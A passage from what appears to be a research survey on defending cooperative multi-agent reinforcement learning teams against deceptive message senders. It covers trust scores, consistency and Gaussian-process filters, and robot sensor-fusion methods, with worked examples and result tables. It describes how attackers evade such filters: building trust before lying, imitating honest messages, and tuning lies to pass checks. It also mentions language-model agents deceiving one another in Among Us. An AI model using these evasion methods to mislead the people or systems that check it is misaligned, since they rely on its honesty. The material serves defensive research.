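The same calculation is simpler in odds. Trust of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the sender is honest. Each match multiplies the odds by four, and each mismatch divides them by four. The factor is four because, in this example, a match is four times as likely from an honest sender as from a dishonest one, and a mismatch is four times as likely from a dishonest sender. If both kinds of sender were equally likely to take the observed action, seeing it would leave trust at 0.9.

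### The theory-of-mind defence

In psychology, theory of mind means reasoning about what others know and intend. Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, built a defence on this idea for the coverage task that Blumenkamp and Prorok had used. They call a message self-committing when the sender's observed action is consistent with it, and they argue that a receiver should ignore messages that are not self-committing.

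The check works as follows:

1. The sender transmits its observation in readable form, not in a learned code.
2. The receiver feeds that observation into its own policy, which honest teammates share, and gets the action it would take in the sender's place.
3. At the next step, the receiver compares this with what the sender did. It also uses its value function, a learned estimate of future reward, to calculate how much worse the sender's action was than the best one available. If the loss is below a threshold, the action counts as consistent.
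4. Trust starts at 1. It rises when the sender takes the predicted action and falls when it does not. The size of a fall is s × (inconsistent actions so far) / t, where t is the time step and s is a constant. Rises use the count of consistent actions.

The value function keeps the receiver from recording an offence when a sender merely picks one of two equally good moves.

This rule, which is not Bayes' rule, penalizes early mismatches much more than late ones. Piazza and Behzadan set s to 3.7, so a first mismatch at step 2 lowers trust by 1.85, which is more than any sender has, while a first mismatch at step 100 lowers it by only 0.037. If trust stays between 0 and 1, a sender with a clean record of 100 steps could produce seven mismatches in a row before the eighth reduced its trust to zero.

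The defence needs no extra training because the receiver's own policy already serves as a model of an honest teammate. If the team retrains, this model changes with it, but the KTH predictors would need retraining.

Piazza and Behzadan tested their theory-of-mind defence with three cooperative agents and one self-interested agent that had learned to send false messages. They compared it with a filter trained to recognise normal messages and reject unusual ones. At first, the two protected the team's coverage about equally well. The cooperative agents then trained for another six million steps alongside the self-interested one, which changed the messages the cooperative agents sent. The theory-of-mind defence still worked as well as before, but the filter became ineffective, probably because honest messages no longer resembled the ones it was trained to accept.

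The defence wrongly distrusted cooperative agents more often than it wrongly trusted the self-interested one. It also cannot distinguish a false report from a selfish move. A selfish agent that reports its surroundings truthfully will still depart from the team's policy, so the receiver will start ignoring its accurate reports. The self-interested agent in the test both lied and moved selfishly, so the results do not show how well the defence would detect lies alone.

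The method also depends on strong assumptions. All honest agents must share a policy or have access to each other's. In the tests, each agent always took its most probable action, which made prediction easy. A trusted third party had to verify positions. Requiring readable observations may also be risky, since Standen and colleagues did much more damage to teams that shared raw observations than to teams with a small learned vocabulary.

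### TrustCommNet: predicting the message from the movement

In *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Networks*, Parada and Angeloudis (2024) present TrustCommNet, a defence for cooperative driving that uses a vehicle's movements to predict its message. A recurrent network takes the vehicle's pose (its position and heading) and a memory of its past behaviour, and outputs the message an honest vehicle would probably send. A second network compares this prediction with the actual message and produces a trust score. If the score is too low, the receiver blocks the message and builds a replacement from the prediction and its own observation.

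The receiver can finish this check before it acts on the message. But the predictor has to learn alongside the driving policy, from the difference between predicted and actual messages. Vehicles must also know each other's true positions.

Parada and Angeloudis tested it in three simulated road scenes against two earlier communication methods, IC3Net and MAGIC, which had no such check. Before the attack, every method succeeded in over 99% of episodes. The attacker made small changes to messages, within a fixed limit, to push receivers towards their worst actions. The attacker did this only when a policy strongly preferred one action. The table gives the success rate when the teams first faced this attack.

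| Success rate under attack (%) | Highway | Intersection | Lane merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC3Net | 75.5 | 34.0 | 32.5 |
| MAGIC | 90.8 | 52.0 | 84.0 |
| TrustCommNet | 99.3 | 99.0 | 97.6 |

Vehicles had to reach their destinations without colliding, so these figures reflect both performance and safety, but they do not include a separate collision rate. When the unprotected methods trained under attack, MAGIC recovered in all three scenes, while IC3Net failed to recover in two of them within 200,000 steps.

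At an intersection with eight vehicles, TrustCommNet succeeded in about 99% of episodes whether there was one attacker or five, while IC3Net's success rate fell from 25.6% to 3.8%. Surprisingly, a majority of attackers made no difference to TrustCommNet, possibly because the vehicles hardly needed messages. They could detect others up to 80 metres away but exchange messages only within 60 metres, so a receiver could often see the sender directly. Parada and Angeloudis did not report a run with every message blocked, which would have shown how much the trust score contributed.

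The attacker also tried only to cause bad decisions, not to keep its trust score high, so the results are limited evidence about an adaptive attacker that pursues both goals.

### TIF: a filter for drones that are already trained

In *Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies*, Rudzītis and Chiumento (2025) added a filter, TIF, to a trained policy without changing the policy itself. TIF checks incoming data before the policy receives them. They tested it on three simulated drones that had learned to fly in a V formation with perfect communication.

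TIF measures how much a drone's data have changed since the last step, whether its new position follows from its previous velocity, how far its data differ from its teammates', and how well the drone fits the formation. An outlier test compares these measurements with about 60,000 sets recorded during normal flight, and flags the message if its measurements are much more isolated than their nearest neighbours. TIF replaces a flagged message with either an average of recent values or a projection from the last two trusted ones.

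Most of this compares a drone's reports with its own earlier reports, not with movements a teammate has seen. *Predictive & Trust-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Renganathan, Mondal and Tsourdos, 2025) uses a similar idea outside reinforcement learning. Its agents announce where they expect to be over the next several steps, and neighbours trust an agent less when its new announcement differs from its previous one. This check would not lower trust in an agent that keeps announcing the same false plan.

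Rudzītis and Chiumento simulated three communication failures: frozen messages that repeat old values, a constant offset, and random noise. In a separate test of detection, TIF reached an F1 score of 0.999. F1 combines the share of flagged messages that were bad with the share of bad messages that were flagged, and a perfect score is 1. Using only changes over time gave a score of 0.997.

TIF improved the formation much less. It reduced the average formation error by 6.8% overall, with reductions of 9.5% under noise, 6.8% under offsets and 3.8% under freezing. The reduction was 8.3% when 10% of messages were bad and about 6% when 20% or 30% were. Substituting a recent average worked better than projecting a trend.

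Near-perfect detection may have helped so little because the substitute for a bad message is only a guess. Each drone also knew its place in the formation from its own sensors, so bad messages may have done little harm even without detection.

Rudzītis and Chiumento report a detection accuracy of 99.9%, which seems high given that they set the threshold to flag the most unusual 5% of normal data. If half the test messages were normal and TIF flagged 5% of those, its accuracy could not exceed 97.5%. The test may have contained few normal messages, or unusually regular ones. Rudzītis and Chiumento leave attackers that imitate normal behaviour to future work. An obvious one to test is a sender that shifts its reported position slightly at each step.

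### Trust that agents learn

Piazza and Behzadan wrote their update rule by hand, but agents can also learn whom to trust. In an early paper, *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Fung (2022) let agents learn which neighbours to communicate with while they tried to agree on a proposal. The agents reached agreement more often despite unreliable members.

In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) gave each agent a running estimate of which teammate was adversarial. The policy takes this estimate as an input, so an agent can cooperate with some teammates and guard against others. They proved that, given enough time, such a policy does at least as well against a worst-case adversary as one that never updates its initial beliefs. Kazari and Dán's 2026 defence develops this approach by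 also estimating how badly a teammate is compromised.

More recent work extends trust to agents with separate rewards. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents learn to assign reputations from their own encounters and from gossip. Gossip can warn an agent about a stranger, but it is also a message that a dishonest agent could falsify. *In Trust We Survive* (Chen, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) uses no messages. Each agent adjusts its trust according to how well it has recently fared, but the agent cannot tell from this which sender to doubt.

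A learned trust signal can also be misleading. Murimi derived a trust signal from how strongly each traffic-light agent used its communication links. When compromised agents received reversed queue information, the signal had an average AUC of 0.719 on a network of 25 junctions but 0.331 on one of 100. An AUC below 0.5 means honest agents tended to look more suspicious than compromised ones.

A simpler check on the consistency of messages reached 0.736 on the smaller network, against 0.589 for a detector that used only behaviour. When lights were stuck on one setting, the message check did slightly worse than the behavioural detector (0.551 against 0.584). Message checks therefore seem to help most where action checks are weak, though Murimi reports no result for the simpler check on the larger network.

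### Earning trust before abusing it

A sender can behave well until others trust it and then start to lie. Security researchers call alternating between good behavior and lying an on-off attack. Li and colleagues' proof does not cover this attack, because they assume that an agent is either honest or adversarial for a whole episode.

Bayes' rule is vulnerable if it uses the same assumption. In the example above, ten matches raise the odds of honesty from 9 to 1 to more than nine million to 1. It then takes twelve mismatches to bring trust in the sender below one half, compared with two without the good record. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) adds up noisy trust scores over time, so a later change also takes longer to show after a longer good record.

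One remedy is to let old evidence fade. *Trust-MARL* (2025), a method for cars merging onto a motorway, uses

new trust = (1 − α) × old trust + α × (1 if the latest action was cooperative, otherwise 0).

With α = 0.2, a fully trusted car's trust score drops below 0.5 after four bad actions, but a single good action raises it to 0.53. *An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* (2025) criticises earlier schemes for this weakness. Its scheme keeps track of past behaviour and increases the penalty with each bad transaction.

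Another remedy is to make trust fall faster than it rises. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) applied this rule to networks whose users pass pieces of a stream to one another, and *Trustworthy mobile edge caching* (2026) uses a version in which a few good interactions cannot earn much trust. If each mismatch lowers trust by 0.3 and each match raises it by 0.05, an attacker must act honestly six times for every lie to keep its trust steady.

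Lowering trust sharply after a mismatch limits how often an attacker can lie but does not prevent one well-timed lie. It can also punish honest senders. If trust rises by 0.05 when a sender's actions match the receiver's prediction and falls by 0.3 when they don't, an honest sender whose actions match 80% of the time has an average trust change of 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.3 = −0.02 per step. Its teammates will eventually stop listening to it. A steep penalty is therefore safe only when the receiver can predict honest behaviour accurately.

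### Late evidence and lies that match the sender's actions

In the theory-of-mind defence, the sender's action arrives one step after its message, so the receiver may already have acted on the message. This delay is acceptable when a lie leads to a few extra steps of searching, but not when it causes a crash.

A receiver can sometimes judge a message in advance by asking what the sender would gain from a lie. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, did this for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and then move simultaneously. When one player proposes a joint plan, their method estimates three quantities:

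- how much the receiver would gain by following the plan if the proposer kept its word
- how much the receiver would lose if the proposer broke it
- how much the proposer would gain from breaking it while the receiver complied

A classifier combines these numbers with the wording of the message. In a test on 1,000 messages between human players, 80 of which were lies, 95% of the messages it flagged were lies. That figure does not measure the share of lies it caught. The method also requires an estimate of the proposer's payoffs, and a receiver may not have one for a hijacked teammate.

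Some messages can never be usefully checked against what the sender does. For example, a drone might falsely report that a distant area has already been searched. If the drone was not going there anyway, it would make the same next move as an honest drone, so watching it does not reveal whether the report is true.

An adaptive attacker could create this situation deliberately. It could first choose its action, then look for the most harmful message that would make that action seem right. Against the theory-of-mind defence, it could test candidate messages on its own copy of the team's policy. None of the experiments on the theory-of-mind defence, TrustCommNet or TIF included such an attacker.

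Language-model agents already coordinate words and actions in games. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) had agents play a version of Among Us in which two hidden imposters try to eliminate six crewmates without being voted out. The imposters invented alibis during discussions and pretended to do the crew's tasks between discussions. Of the kinds of deception recorded, imitating ordinary crewmates most clearly separated the models that won as imposters from those that lost. An imposter that stood at a task and pretended to do it can later say truthfully that it was there, and a witness would confirm it.

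## Comparing neighbours' messages with one another

When a drone falsely reports that it has searched a distant area, its movements may not show that the report is false, but a message from another drone that can see part of the area may contradict it. The communication filter that Mitchell and colleagues built in 2020 relies on such overlaps between nearby agents' views. It learns from normal observations how closely two agents' messages should agree, given their relative position. It then estimates the probability that each incoming message is true and weights the message by that probability. The filter uses only messages from the current time step, so it doesn't use senders' earlier lies or their actions.

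### Putting messages in a common form

All honest agents use the same encoder, a neural network that compresses an observation into a short list of numbers called latent variables. For each latent variable, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the agent sends these numbers as its message. A large standard deviation means the observation left that variable uncertain.

A second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the observation from the latent variables. The two networks form a variational autoencoder. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises latent values that are improbable under a prior, a distribution describing which values are typical. The standard prior treats every observation as independent and gives each latent variable a bell curve centred on 0, whatever other agents see.

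Mitchell and colleagues replaced this with a joint prior, a Gaussian process over positions, which gives any group of agents a single multivariate Gaussian over all their latent variables. Each agent's latent variables still follow the ordinary bell curve. Another network uses the relative position of each pair of agents to compute the covariances between their latent variables. Two drones side by side should send almost the same values, while two whose views barely overlap can send very different ones.

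The encoder and decoder learn by maximising

(accuracy of rebuilding) − β × D(encoder's output ‖ joint prior),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and β sets the balance between the two aims. The network that produces the covariances learns by reducing the same kind of divergence, one pair of agents at a time. None of this training needs examples of attacks.

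The method guarantees consistent covariances only for pairs. With three agents, the network could predict that A agrees closely with B and B with C, but that A hardly agrees with C at all, which is impossible. Mitchell and colleagues found that this happened early in training but almost never after training had settled.

### Three explanations for each message

The filter considers three hypotheses about each agent:

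- **Truth.** The agent's latent values come from the joint prior, so they are correlated with those of other truthful agents as their positions imply.
- **Plausible lie.** The message describes a scene the agent could have met somewhere, but one unrelated to its real surroundings. Its latent values follow the ordinary bell curve, independently of everyone else's.
- **Implausible lie.** The message need not describe any realistic scene. All latent values are equally likely, however extreme.

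A complete explanation *h* assigns one hypothesis to every agent in the neighbourhood, including the receiver. Bayes' rule gives its posterior probability, the probability after the messages have arrived:

P(h | messages) ∝ P(messages | h) × P(h).

The prior P(h) of an explanation *h* is the product of the prior probabilities of the hypotheses that *h* assigns. Calculating P(messages | h) exactly is too hard, so the filter approximates its logarithm by −D(messages ‖ prior under h). An explanation scores higher the closer the messages are to what it predicts. The approximation assumes that the encoder's errors matter equally under every hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues consider this well justified for truth and plausible lies, but less justified for implausible lies.

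The confidence weight cᵢ(j) that receiver *i* gives sender *j* is the total posterior probability of the explanations in which *j* is truthful. Because the number of explanations grows quickly, the filter evaluates only those with at most a set number of liars.

The weights enter a graph neural network layer, which combines information from linked agents:

output = σ( A zᵢ + Σⱼ cᵢ(j) B zⱼ / √(nᵢnⱼ) ).

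Here zⱼ is a sample from the distribution in agent *j*'s message, A and B are learned matrices, nᵢ is the number of agents in *i*'s neighbourhood, and σ is a simple non-linear function. A weight of 0 removes the sender's message from the sum. If every weight is 1, this is an ordinary message-summing layer, so a team can train without the weights and add them later.

### A worked example with one number

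Suppose there is one latent variable and one sender. Honest values have variance 1, and the sender's and receiver's positions imply a correlation of 0.9 between their honest values. The receiver's value is 1, which it treats as certain. Before reading the message, the receiver assigns probability 0.9 to it being true, 0.1 to it being a plausible lie and, for now, 0 to it being an implausible lie.

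If the sender is truthful, its value follows a bell curve with mean 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If it is lying, the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. A message of −1 has a probability density of 0.00007 under truth and 0.242 under a lie, so its weight is

(0.9 × 0.00007) / (0.9 × 0.00007 + 0.1 × 0.242) ≈ 0.003.

A message of 0.8 has densities of 0.89 and 0.29, which give it a weight of about 0.97.

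The message −1 is suspicious only because the receiver, which sees nearly the same scene, has observed 1. On its own, −1 would be ordinary, since almost a third of honest values are at least that far from 0. If the sender were further away and the correlation were 0.5, the same message would get a weight of 0.79.

At a correlation of 0, truth and a plausible lie predict the same values. With only these two hypotheses, every message would keep its prior weight of 0.9, even an absurd value such as 5. The third hypothesis, an implausible lie, lowers the weight of such values. If the prior is 0.9 for truth and 0.05 for each kind of lie, and an implausible lie is equally likely to fall anywhere between −50 and 50, a message of 5 gets a weight of about 0.003.

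The priors control how readily the filter gives messages less weight. For their first experiment, Mitchell and colleagues set the priors so that honest agents received an average weight of 0.9.

### Classifying an image from six small views

In that experiment, six agents each guessed whether a 32-by-32-pixel photograph showed an aeroplane or a car. Each agent saw only a 9-by-9-pixel patch and received messages from all the others. One agent could be an attacker, whose network turned the honest message into a false one. The attackers ranged across the four levels of knowledge described earlier, from faulty to omniscient.

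Mitchell and colleagues compared their Gaussian-process filter with two simpler ones that judged each message alone. The size filter rejected any message whose latent values were too large overall. The plausibility filter used the same kind of probability calculation as the Gaussian-process filter but ignored correlations between agents. With no attacker, accuracy was between 72% and 76% under every arrangement.

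| Accuracy with one attacker (%) | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 74.2 | 50.2 | 54.9 | – |
| Size filter | 71.4 | 72.3 | 56.3 | – |
| Plausibility filter | 72.7 | 73.3 | – | 54.0 |
| Gaussian-process filter | 74.6 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 63.5 |

The naive attacker reduced the unprotected team to guessing, which is right half the time with two categories. All three filters stopped this attacker because its messages were extreme. A cautious attacker kept its messages within the normal range and completely defeated the size filter, which gave it an average weight of 1.00.

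The clearest evidence for comparing messages comes from one attacker that appears twice in the table. Mitchell and colleagues trained it with full knowledge of the plausibility filter, and it cut that filter's accuracy to 54.0%. They then used it as the cautious attacker against the Gaussian-process filter, and accuracy stayed at 73.5%. Its messages described patches that were believable but didn't fit with the others.

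Faulty messages did little harm even without a filter, so the weights are a better measure than accuracy of how well each filter detected them. The two simpler filters gave the faulty sender average weights of about 0.95, while the Gaussian-process filter gave it consistently low weights.

Only the omniscient attacker, which was trained against the Gaussian-process filter, did serious damage to the team using that filter. It raised the team's loss (the error measure used in training) by 0.148, compared with 0.106 when the team used the plausibility filter, so part of its success was specific to the filter it was trained against.

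### More liars than the filter allows for

The designer must set the maximum number of liars that the filter will consider. Mitchell and colleagues varied this limit in teams of eight that contained one, two or three cautious attackers.

| Accuracy (%) | Limit of 1 | Limit of 2 | Limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attacker | 76.8 | 74.6 | 75.1 |
| 2 attackers | 57.8 | 74.8 | 73.7 |
| 3 attackers | 52.2 | 53.6 | 70.7 |

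Accuracy stayed above 70% when the limit was at least as high as the number of attackers, but fell to between 53% and 58% when there was one attacker more than the limit. This sharp drop is expected because the correct explanation is then missing from the filter's list. The posterior probabilities must still add up to 1, so the filter cannot reject every explanation on the list. It instead divides the probability among explanations that wrongly label at least one attacker as truthful.

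Setting the limit too high lowered accuracy much less. With only one attacker, raising the limit from one to three lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

Raising the limit does not help against liars that outnumber the honest agents and support each other. Suppose that the receiver's value is 1, two neighbours both send −1, and every pair should have a correlation of 0.9. The formula allows that the receiver may be the one in error. With a limit of one liar, this is by far the best explanation of the three values, so each false message gets a weight above 0.999. Raising the limit to two lowers each weight only to about 0.94.

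The receiver may also have no basis for choosing the filter's settings in advance. *CP-uniGuard* (2025), a defence for agents that pool what their sensors detect, tests groups of agents for agreement. Unlike an earlier method, ROBOSAC, it selects the groups without a prior estimate of how likely an agent is to be malicious.

### The coverage task with a filter

Mitchell and colleagues also tested the filter on the coverage task, in which a self-interested agent learns to mislead its five teammates about which cells the team has visited. They measured coverage after 58 steps, the time six agents would need to finish if each entered a new cell at every step.

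A naive sender reduced the team's coverage to 64% of an honest team's without the filter and to 92% with it. An omniscient sender trained with the filter on reduced it to 80%.

Team coverage includes the cells that the self-interested agent visits, so it can hide harm to the others. The next table separates them.

| Share of free cells covered after 58 steps (%) | Each honest agent | Self-interested agent |
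|---|---|---|
| Honest team | 11.7 | – |
| Naive sender, no filter | 5.8 | 15.7 |
| Naive sender, filter | 11.3 | 8.6 |
| Omniscient sender, no filter | 7.4 | 15.4 |
| Omniscient sender, filter | 8.3 | 15.1 |

Against the naive sender, the filter restored nearly all the coverage the honest agents had lost. The team still covered slightly less ground than an honest team, mainly because the self-interested agent covered less once the others no longer relied on its messages.

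The omniscient sender was much more successful, covering almost as much ground with the filter on as with it off. Each honest agent covered 8.3% of the cells, 29% less than in an honest team, while agents in a cooperative team without messages covered 7.6% each. So when the sender knew the filter, the honest agents kept little of the benefit of communicating, although the team without messages had the advantage of facing no selfish rival.

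A stronger attacker than the omniscient sender may exist. During the sender's training, the filter could compare messages from the whole team, but in the test it could compare only those from within communication range. The sender therefore learned to beat a filter with more information than it had in the test, and its messages may have been more cautious than necessary. Its training also penalised messages that differed too much from the honest ones.

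### Why a harmless filter cannot catch every liar

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the omniscient sender's success reflects a limit on all message filters. A filter that barely reduces an honest team's performance must let almost all honest messages through. A capable liar can make its messages as similar to honest ones as it needs to, so some lies will always pass.

No filter can detect a liar that sends exactly what an honest agent would send, but such a liar does no harm. To mislead the receiver, it must deviate from the honest message, and the further it deviates, the more likely the filter is to detect it. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that filters should be judged by the damage done by the strongest attack that can get past them, not by the share of liars they detect.

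The worked example shows how this limits an attacker. Suppose that the receiver averages its own value of 1 with the incoming message *m*, in proportion to their weights:

average = (1 + c × m) / (1 + c).

Without a filter, c is always 1. A message of −1 lowers the average to 0, and a more extreme message can lower it as far as the attacker likes. With the filter, a message of −1 gets almost no weight, and the average stays above 0.99. The lowest average an attacker can then achieve is about 0.58, by sending a message of about 0, which gets a weight of 0.71.

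This limit is looser when the agents' views overlap less, because honest messages then vary more and larger lies can pass the filter. If the correlation is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the attacker can send −1.9 and bring the average down to about −0.06.

Small lies can also do harm. In the search task, even the smaller false coordinate made the fifth drone miss the beacon. Limiting the size of a lie protects a team only if the team's decisions do not depend heavily on small differences.

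The filter cut the damage from the worst attacks by roughly half, measured by accuracy in the image test and by coverage in the coverage task. In the image test, the worst attack lowered the team's accuracy by about 25 percentage points without the filter and 13 with it. In the coverage task, the worst attack reduced each honest agent's coverage by 5.9 points without the filter and 3.4 with it. Mitchell and colleagues prefer to measure the image test by loss, which the worst attack raised by 578% without the filter and 29% with it. This measure exaggerates the improvement because it penalises confident mistakes very heavily.

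The argument rules out perfect detection from messages, but a receiver can use other evidence. Mitchell and colleagues suggest remembering each sender's past messages and comparing what a sender reports with what it does. Either would leave an omniscient sender fewer lies that could go undetected. Over a hundred steps, for example, a receiver could notice that a sender always errs slightly in the same direction, even if each message looks normal on its own.

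### What the filter needs from a team

Xue and colleagues objected in 2022 that the filter applies only to attention-based communication, in which receivers give messages different weights. This is partly right, since each message has to be multiplied by its confidence weight before the receiver adds the messages up. Xue and colleagues also described the filter as a defence against random attacks and said that its performance against deliberately designed ones was unclear. That is wrong about the 2020 experiments, which included attackers trained to cause harm and one trained against the filter itself.

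The filter's other requirements probably limit its use more. Messages must encode what the sender observes, so a team that exchanges plans or a code it invented would have to change how it communicates. For the coverage task, Mitchell and colleagues trained one team to collect observations, fitted the encoder and joint prior to them, and then trained a new team from scratch with the encoder fixed. All honest agents must also share that encoder, so the method would have to be extended to work with mixed teams.

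Receivers must also know where their neighbours are, because a sender that could fake its position could greatly increase the weight given to its message. In the worked example, the message of −1 would get a weight of 0.79 instead of 0.003 if its sender convinced the receiver that it was far enough away for the correlation to be 0.5.

Checking messages for agreement is also in tension with learning from them. A message that confirms what the receiver can already see adds little, and the most useful messages may be the ones that differ most. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a communication method based on this reasoning. When a receiver uses messages to extend its picture of the surroundings, the method gives more weight to senders whose observations are less like its own. The least similar message can get up to about seven times the weight of the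 most similar one. This could favour a liar that contradicts the receiver. The joint prior reduces the conflict by assuming agreement only where views overlap, but it cannot check the parts of a message that describe things no other agent can see.

Murimi's traffic-light study provides some independent evidence that checking messages for consistency is useful, but not that it is reliable. The message check had an average AUC of 0.632 across three kinds of attack on the smaller network, compared with 0.612 for the main detector. The study does not explain in detail how the check measures consistency.

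### Successors that accumulate evidence

Recent methods for robots still compare overlapping views but add a memory. The robots send readable lists of the objects they detect instead of learned encodings, so a receiver can check a specific claim, such as that a pedestrian is at a particular spot.

*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) estimates trust in agents and in reported objects together. MATE first works out which parts of the scene each agent can see, allowing for buildings and vehicles that block its view. If an agent reports an object that others should also see, the others' reports raise or lower trust in the object. Trust in the object then raises or lowers trust in the agents that reported or missed it. Negative evidence can count for more than positive evidence, and old evidence fades.

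MATE does not assume that any agent is honest, not even the one receiving the messages. This is useful when an attacker may have compromised the receiver. However, MATE relies on a trusted computing centre to combine the reports. In simulated city junctions with four agents, it removed 94% of the tracking error that attacks had added and identified compromised agents with nearly 90% accuracy.

MATE's rules for turning agreement into trust are written by hand. *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a learned network called NeST-Bayes. For each robot, the method builds a graph of which robots reported an object, which should have seen it but did not, and which agree or conflict. The network turns this graph into a score *s* between 0 and 1 for each robot and object. The method then adds *s* to a running count of good evidence and 1 − *s* to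 a running count of bad evidence. Trust is the good count divided by the sum of both counts.

In tests, attackers could invent objects or hide real ones, up to five per step. A conservative attacker mostly reported false objects that its neighbours already seemed to support, and hid real ones that nobody else had reported. An aggressive attacker contradicted its neighbours more often. The table gives precision, which is the share of accepted robots that were honest or the share of accepted objects that were real.

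| Precision (%) | Accept everything | MATE | NeST-Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative attackers: robots | 85.1 | 83.8 | 86.5 |
| Conservative attackers: objects | 88.3 | 96.3 | 97.0 |
| Aggressive attackers: robots | 85.1 | 93.6 | 98.8 |
| Aggressive attackers: objects | 86.1 | 97.6 | 98.3 |
| 40–50% of robots attacking: robots | 62.1 | 58.9 | 89.1 |
| 40–50% of robots attacking: objects | 80.6 | 81.5 | 93.3 |

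The results for conservative attackers support the imitation argument. Even after 100 steps, NeST-Bayes was hardly better at identifying honest robots than a rule that accepted everyone, and MATE was slightly worse. But both methods removed most of the false objects. A team can therefore filter out many false reports without knowing which robots sent them, and this matters more to its decisions than correctly identifying the attackers.

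When Wang and colleagues merged all the relations in the graph into a single type, so that the method could no longer distinguish agreement from contradiction, precision for robots fell from 97.2% to 86.8% in a mixed set of attacks. The full method also worked without retraining in a more realistic warehouse simulation, where shelves often blocked the robots' views and two of the five robots were attackers. It accepted 92% of the honest robots and 85% of the real objects, with precision of 92.5% for robots and 97.3% for objects.

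These attackers followed a fixed formula based on their neighbours' reports. They did not train against NeST-Bayes, so they were less dangerous than the omniscient sender of 2020. They also reported their own positions truthfully. The tests measured which reports the system accepted, not how well a team using those reports performed its task.

Methods that accumulate evidence can also offer statistical guarantees. In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026), each robot repeatedly tests every incoming link. A detector scores the link at each step, and the robot calculates a range that should contain the link's true average score. The robot accepts the link only when the whole range is above one half. The calculation accounts for checking after every step, so repeated checks do not raise the chance of admitting a compromised link.

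Honest robots eventually accept every honest link, as long as the detector is better than chance. Since the robot tests each link separately, this guarantee does not require an honest majority. It held in hardware trials in which malicious robots vastly outnumbered honest ones, and the method scaled to 500 robots in simulation. The drawback is a delay at the start, when a robot has not yet accepted anyone. If each score were either right or wrong and the detector were right 60% of the time, a standard bound shows that about 230 scores would be enough to establish with 99% confidence that the detector was better than chance. A test that allows for constant checking would typically need more.

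Comparing neighbours' messages could supply the scores, but perhaps not in a team where so many robots send misleading messages. If most of a robot's neighbours send the same misleading message, the honest messages will look inconsistent and the detector may do worse than chance, in which case the guarantee would no longer apply. The guarantee also does not protect against a sender whose messages are close enough to honest ones to score above one half on average.

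## Training a filter to repair or down-weight false messages

The Gaussian-process filter learned only from honest messages. Designers can also simulate an attack and train a filter on the false messages it produces. Xue and colleagues did this in 2022 with a filter meant to turn a false message back into the honest one. ADMAC, from 2024, leaves the message unchanged but reduces its influence on the receiver's decision.

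### Finding and rebuilding a false message

Xue and colleagues needed an attacker before they could train a filter. They took a trained team, chose one member at random and gave it an extra network that corrupts its outgoing messages. The network's input is what the agent has seen, done and received, together with the honest message *m* that it was about to send. Its output is a vector δ, and the agent then sends either

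m + δ  or  (1 − ω)m + ωδ,

where ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the honest message the attack replaces. The attacker learns by trial and error to minimise the team's reward, with a small penalty for moving far from the honest message.

The filter sits between the senders and the receivers and works in two stages:

1. A detector takes one message and outputs the probability that it needs repair. The filter flags the message at random with that probability.
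2. A reconstructor turns each flagged message into a new one, while unflagged messages pass unchanged.

Both networks see only messages. If a message contradicts something the receiver has just observed, the filter has no way to use that fact.

Training maximises

(reward from the detector's choices) + β₁ × log P(correct label) − β₂ × (honest message − rebuilt message)².

The reward term gives more weight to errors that lose the team a game than to harmless ones. The labels record which messages were false, which Xue and colleagues knew because they ran the attack themselves. Without labels, the detector would have to find good choices by chance among a very large number of possible messages. The squared error trains the reconstructor, which is also trained on honest messages that it should return unchanged, so that a false alarm does little damage.

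Suppose that in the search task the fourth sender's honest message is (20, 29), and the attacker blends it with (100, 29), using ω = 0.3. The result is (44, 29), the smaller of the two lies used earlier. A reconstructor that has learned this pattern can reverse it, because (44 − 0.3 × 100) / 0.7 = 20. But if the attacker replaces the honest message with a fixed (44, 29), the message no longer depends on the true coordinate, so the reconstructor can only guess it.

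Filtering was easier for Xue and colleagues than it would have been if the attacker replaced messages outright. The attacks they describe do not automatically erase the honest message, and the penalty discourages the attacker from learning to cancel it out.

### Results against a fixed attacker

Xue and colleagues tested the filter on three ways of communicating. In each case they trained the attacker first, then trained the filter while the attacker kept sending false messages but no longer learned.

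CommNet gives each agent the average of the messages sent at the previous step. Three predators using it chased six prey on a 7-by-7 grid, and a catch required at least two of them to try for the same prey at once. Failed attempts carried no penalty in one version of the task and a half-point penalty in the other. Early in the attacker's training, when its messages were little more than noise, the team's return hardly changed. After training, the attacker cut the return by 40% in the version without a penalty and by 33% in the other. The filter brought the return back towards its original level.

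TarMAC lets receivers give more weight to the messages most relevant to them. In this test, cars had to cross road junctions without colliding. The easy task had one junction and up to five cars, and the hard one had four junctions and up to twenty cars.

| Success rate with TarMAC (%) | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.9 | 94.9 |
| Attack, no filter | 87.2 | 88.8 |
| Attack, filter | 96.4 | 93.2 |

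The filter recovered a little under three quarters of the loss in both tasks, but only the easy task provides clear evidence of an improvement. In the hard task, the 95% confidence intervals were about ±7 points without the filter and ±8 with it, both larger than the 4.5-point improvement.

NDQ trains agents to keep their messages short but informative about which action to take. Xue and colleagues tested NDQ in two StarCraft II battles where communication is essential. The attack sharply reduced its win rate, and the filter brought it back to about 60% in one battle and 55% in the other.

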